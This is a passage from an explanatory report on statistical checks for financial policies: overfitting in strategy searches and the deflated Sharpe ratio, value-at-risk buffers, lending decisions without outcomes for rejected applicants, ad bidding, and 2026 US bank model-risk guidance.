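Replaying a strategy costs almost nothing, so analysts try many and keep the best. Suppose every strategy they try is worthless, with a true Sharpe ratio of zero, and the results are independent. Over five years of data, the best one will still look good:

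| Strategies tried | Expected Sharpe ratio of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 |

For comparison, holding a fund that tracks the US stock market had a ratio of 0.98 over the five years Gencay used to design strategies. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) add that when returns depend on past returns, an overfitted strategy can be expected to lose money afterwards, rather than earn nothing.

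The best-known evidence from real strategies is *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016), which followed 888 strategies developed on the Quantopian platform. According to a summary by LeCompte, backtest results explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in later results. That figure probably makes backtests look less informative than they are, because the later period lasted only about eight months. A Sharpe ratio estimated from eight months has a standard error of about 1.2, so even an excellent backtest could not have predicted it well.

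Newer results vary more. *AutoAlphaBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that search for trading signals, lists six examples whose Sharpe ratios were all lower on held-out data. One fell from 3.59 to −0.12, while another fell only from 4.79 to 4.05. These examples were selected as illustrations, so they show the range of outcomes but not how common each is.

**Correcting for the search.** The standard correction comes from Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*. It compares the winner with the best result that chance alone would be expected to produce, instead of with zero:

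DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − skew × SR + (kurt − 1) × SR²/4) )

Here SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period, T is the number of periods, and Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability. SR₀ is the expected highest Sharpe ratio among N worthless strategies, as in the table. The skewness and kurtosis of the returns increase the standard error for a profitable strategy that occasionally suffers very large losses. Analysts usually ask for a DSR of at least 0.95.

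Suppose the best of 100 strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years, with nearly normal returns. If it were the only strategy tested, its ratio would be 3.4 standard errors above zero. But it is only 0.83 standard errors above the 1.13 expected from chance (SR₀), so its DSR is 0.80 and it fails. SR₀ can become very high when records are short. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), with 545 trials and 139 test days, it is 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 per year.

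If the analyst has counted every trial, a DSR of 0.95 is a stricter standard than a guarantee with α = 0.05. In the five-year example, a strategy needs a ratio of 1.87 to reach that DSR, and the best of 100 worthless strategies would do so only about 0.15% of the time. Dividing α by 100, the remedy used earlier for multiple candidates, would require a ratio of only 1.47. If the count is incomplete, the DSR can be much too lenient, and nobody can recover the missing trials from the published result. *QuantCortex* (2026) stresses that the correction needs the history of candidate strategies, including how much their results varied.

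A safety test on held-back data doesn't need to account for how many strategies were tried, because the search never uses that data. If the analyst searches three years of data and holds back two, the chosen strategy needs a Sharpe ratio of 1.16 on the held-back years to be distinguishable from zero at α = 0.05, whether the search tried ten strategies or a million. However, the search is poorer because it has less data, and the test period is very short.

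*VST* (2026) illustrates a common confusion about how selection affects held-back results. It reports a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71 on held-back data for 20 portfolios chosen from 852, whose overall median was −0.23. It warns that choosing from so many inflates the 0.71, but it also states that the portfolios were chosen without using the held-back data. If so, the size of the search did not inflate the figure. The remaining concern is that all 20 portfolios were tested over the same period, which may have been a lucky one.

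Gencay applied both corrections to trading strategies proposed by a language model. The best of 102 recorded trials had a ratio of 1.69 on data from 2017 to 2021. This was above the search threshold of 1.21, but the strategy's DSR of 0.86 was too low to pass. On held-back data from 2022 to 2025, its ratio was 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.80 to 1.14. The two corrections agreed, but the interval is so wide that the held-back data alone could not have ruled out a good strategy.

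In five shorter searches, every winner made money on the held-back data, with Sharpe ratios from 0.59 to 0.70, but none had a DSR above 0.29. Holding equal amounts of all the stocks gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.60 over the same years, so the profits are weak evidence of skill and do little to contradict the low DSRs.

Neither correction detects a strategy that uses future information. Gencay planted one that used the next day's return. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 on the design data and 51.5 on the held-out data, and its DSR was 1.00. The only protection was to build the system so that the search could not use future information.

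Held-back data seem the better basis for a guarantee because the result does not depend on anyone honestly reporting the number of trials. They also come from a later period, so they give some evidence about drift. But a firm can use them cleanly only once, and replacing them takes as long as the period they cover. The deflated ratio is most useful as a second check, or when there are too few years of data to hold some back.

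### Value-at-risk when markets break

Banks and funds also forecast how much they might lose. A 99% *value-at-risk*, or VaR, is a threshold that the next day's loss should exceed on only 1% of days. A day when the loss exceeds it is called an *exception*. Adaptive conformal inference suits these forecasts because anyone can check at the end of the day whether the loss exceeded the VaR.

In *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets*, Schmitt (2026) tested such methods on an index of the whole US stock market over 1,751 trading days from 2018 to 2024. Uncorrected 99% forecasts missed on 1.83% to 4.05% of days. Schmitt then tried several ways of adding a safety buffer to each forecast, including adaptive conformal inference, a *time-weighted* buffer, which gives recent forecast errors more influence, and a *regime-weighted* buffer, which also favours errors from days when the market was about as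 volatile as at the time of the forecast.

The table shows the share of days with an exception for two kinds of underlying forecast. The target is 1%. Historical simulation uses the losses of the past 500 days. The GARCH model raises its volatility forecast after turbulent days.

| Forecast and correction | All days | Calmest fifth | Most volatile fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation, adaptive | 1.48% | 1.71% | 2.29% |
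| Historical simulation, time-weighted | 0.86% | 0.85% | 1.14% |
| Historical simulation, regime-weighted | 0.63% | 1.42% | 0.86% |
| GARCH, adaptive | 1.14% | 2.85% | 0.29% |
| GARCH, time-weighted | 0.86% | 2.28% | 0.57% |
| GARCH, regime-weighted | 0.63% | 1.42% | 0.57% |

With historical simulation, the adaptive method came fairly close to its target overall but missed more than twice as often as intended in volatile markets. Schmitt explains that such methods widen the buffer only after a run of misses, so several misses occur each time markets enter a crisis.

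In the GARCH rows, all three corrections missed too often in the fifth of days ranked calmest, and the adaptive one missed almost three times as often as intended. This may be because Schmitt sorts days by the volatility of the preceding 21 days, so the first day of a sudden crash counts as calm. If so, a good volatility model protects a bank only after the first day of a crisis.

These differences are based on only a few exceptions. Each fifth has about 350 days, so 2.29% is eight exceptions and 0.86% is three. Schmitt found the same ranking with historical simulation in the volatile fifth across 16 stock portfolios, with average rates of 1.64%, 1.21% and 0.82%. But all 16 went through the same crises, so they provide less evidence than 16 independent portfolios would.

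The extra safety also costs money, because a higher VaR can force a bank to hold more capital or trade less. For historical simulation, the average VaR rose from 3.4% of the portfolio's value without correction to 4.6% with the adaptive method and 5.2% with regime weighting.

Schmitt proves that the weighted methods achieve their target coverage minus a penalty of twice the weighted average distance between past and present error distributions. If that distance is 0.02, a 99% guarantee falls to 95%. The proof assumes that errors change smoothly over time and between similar market conditions, but after an unprecedented break the methods have no similar days to learn from. Schmitt also leaves out the effect of the risk limits themselves. If many banks sell because their VaR has risen, they may push prices down further, which is active drift again. Such bounds also cover only a single day's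 loss, not a policy's average performance.

### Lending without the rejected applicants' outcomes

A lender cannot see how a loan it did not make would have performed, whereas a trader can look up the price of a stock it did not buy. If a bank rejects everyone below a certain credit score, its probability of approving them is zero, which violates the guarantee's first premise for any candidate policy that would approve some of them.

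Lenders can lack outcomes for most of their applicants. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines the records of a German bank that received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. Lenders often use *reject inference*, a family of methods that estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved. The paper concludes that this bank's data do not determine what reject inference is meant to correct.

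Mansouri (2026) proves more generally in *Hidden Tails* that even unlimited records from the same approval process can leave a prediction model's risk undetermined. The user therefore has to state a limit Γ on the factor by which the odds of default may differ between approved and rejected applicants with the same recorded traits. If 10% of approved applicants of some type default and Γ is 2, the rate among rejected applicants of the same type could be from 5% to 18%. Like the limits on drift described earlier, Γ is an assumption that the records cannot confirm.

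Mansouri compared three models on 390,644 applications to the lender LendingClub in 2012, using the average error on the worst-predicted 5% of cases. A model that gave extra weight to defaults had the lowest error on approved loans but the highest estimated error on all applicants. The estimate for all applicants is uncertain because none of the 180,903 applicants with scores below 660 received a loan, so the analysis had to extrapolate.

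A second experiment avoided that problem by using only loans with known outcomes and hiding about 55% of them in 20 different ways. An analyst who assumed that hidden loans resembled visible ones would have ranked all 120 pairs of models, 16 of them incorrectly. An analyst who allowed the odds to differ by up to a factor of 3, the true limit, would have ranked 37 of 60 pairs correctly and left 23 undecided.

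Selection can also look like drift. If a bank tightens its lending rules, its recorded default rate falls even though borrowers haven't changed, and a curve fitted to those records would forecast a further fall. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) notes that hidden outcomes can create this kind of apparent change. Retraining may make the problem worse. In a toy example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), everyone the lender approves repays, so each round of training on approved cases pushes the model to its most extreme setting.

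The direct remedy is to approve a small random share of the applicants the bank would normally reject. This restores the first premise, but some of these loans will default, and each one can carry a large weight in the evaluation. If the bank approves 2% of these applicants, each loan gets a weight of 50 when the bank evaluates a policy that would approve them all.

### A loan policy that passes just before a downturn

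Even with random approvals, outcomes arrive late. Suppose a bank considers lending to a riskier group that it now rejects. A loan that is repaid earns 8 cents per dollar lent, and a default loses 50 cents. The candidate policy treats all other applicants as the baseline does, so it is better exactly when loans to the new group make a profit, which requires that fewer than 13.8% of them default.

The bank made 5,000 trial loans to randomly chosen members of this group and waited 18 months for the outcomes. Ten percent defaulted, and the average profit was 2.2 cents per dollar. The standard error was 0.25 cents, so the 95% lower bound was 1.8 cents and the candidate passed easily. The bank adopted the policy in January, and a recession started in February.

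| | Trial loans | Loans made after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Share that default | 10% | 18% |
| Average profit per dollar lent | +2.2 cents | −2.4 cents |

A larger trial would only have narrowed the interval around 2.2 cents, and a forecast would not have helped either if the default rate had been steady. Monitoring is slow because the first complete outcomes arrive 18 months after the switch. If the bank makes 1,000 new loans of $10,000 each month, it will have lent $180 million by then and can expect to lose about $4.4 million on it, instead of gaining the roughly $4.0 million estimated from the trial. Early missed payments would give some warning, but stopping new loans would not undo the ones already made.

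As with the walking app, the bank could have reported the break-even default rate, 13.8%, with the test result. Its managers could then have asked whether defaults in this group had ever risen that high in a recession, although the bank might have no record of lending to such people during one.

### Bidding for advertisements

In online advertising, programs bid in an auction each time a page or app has space for an ad. A bidding program can add a small random amount to each bid and record the probabilities, which satisfies the first premise by design. Clicks arrive within seconds and many purchases within days.

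Suppose 1% of clicks lead to a purchase and a new policy raises this to 1.05%. At α = 0.05, it takes about 214,000 clicks under each policy before the t-test's margin shrinks to the size of the gain. A small shop could not collect that many, but a large advertiser might do so in a few days, before conditions have changed much. A mistake costs some of the advertising budget, and the advertiser can go back to the old policy at once. The 2017 forecasts on marketing data came from a similar setting, though they concerned which promotion to choose rather than how much to bid.

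The main difficulty is that auctions are not independent. A policy that bids high in the morning may use up the day's budget by noon, so an episode should be a whole day, and 214,000 clicks may amount to only a few episodes. An advertiser can get more episodes by dividing the budget among regions. A hundred regions over 30 days give 3,000 episodes, although a holiday or a news event affects all the regions together.

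Rivals' bidding programs may respond to higher bids by raising their own. This is active drift, and running two policies side by side does not fully reveal it, because rivals may respond much less to a trial on 5% of the traffic than to a complete switch. The choice of return can also go wrong. A policy that maximises purchases within a day may attract customers who send the goods back a week later.

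### What bank supervisors ask for

In the United States, the main guidance on financial models changed in 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April jointly with two other agencies, replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. It describes three parts of validation:

- **Conceptual soundness:** experts examine the model's design, assumptions and data.
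- **Outcomes analysis:** the bank compares the model's output with what actually happened, for instance in a backtest.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** the bank checks whether the model still performs as expected when its products, clients or market conditions change.

Validation generally comes before a model's first use, but a bank with an urgent need may use the model earlier under tighter controls. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

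The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models in its version, *Model Risk Management* (2026). Both versions exclude generative AI and AI agents. In November, Newsroom America reported, the office gave its examiners a separate framework for these systems, as a resource rather than as new expectations for banks. The framework (OCC, 2026) covers credit decisions and market activities, and suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more damage. Supervision has meanwhile narrowed. In August, Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* that the two agencies had told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks.

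A guarantee at level 1 − α is more precise than the April guidance but much narrower. The guidance sets no failure probability and lets each bank choose its own thresholds for acceptable performance, so a bank could follow it with a test that approves bad models fairly often. But it also calls for experts to question a model's assumptions and intended use, and choosing a smaller α does not check either one. In the lending example, an expert who asked about recessions would have helped more than a smaller α.

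The international Basel rules for value-at-risk (VaR) are closer to a statistical test. A bank counts the exceptions, the days when its loss exceeded its 99% VaR, over about 250 trading days. Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone. More exceptions raise the multiplier that determines how much capital the bank must hold.

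Unlike a safety test, the Basel test treats a model as acceptable until exceptions accumulate. If exceptions are independent, a correct model has an 11% chance of leaving the green zone by having five or more in a year, and a model with twice the permitted rate has a 44% chance of staying in it. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 1%, a bank would need 299 trading days without an exception, which is more than a year. This approach makes sense for a bank that must have some VaR model every day, and the higher capital charge limits the damage from a bad one. But exceptions cluster in crises, so the charge tends to rise when the bank has already lost money.

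No account published by late 2026 describes using a Seldonian test to decide whether to deploy a trading, lending or bidding policy. The published tests on financial and marketing data are simulations or replays of old records. Banks and trading firms seldom disclose how they approve their systems, so some may use such a test privately.
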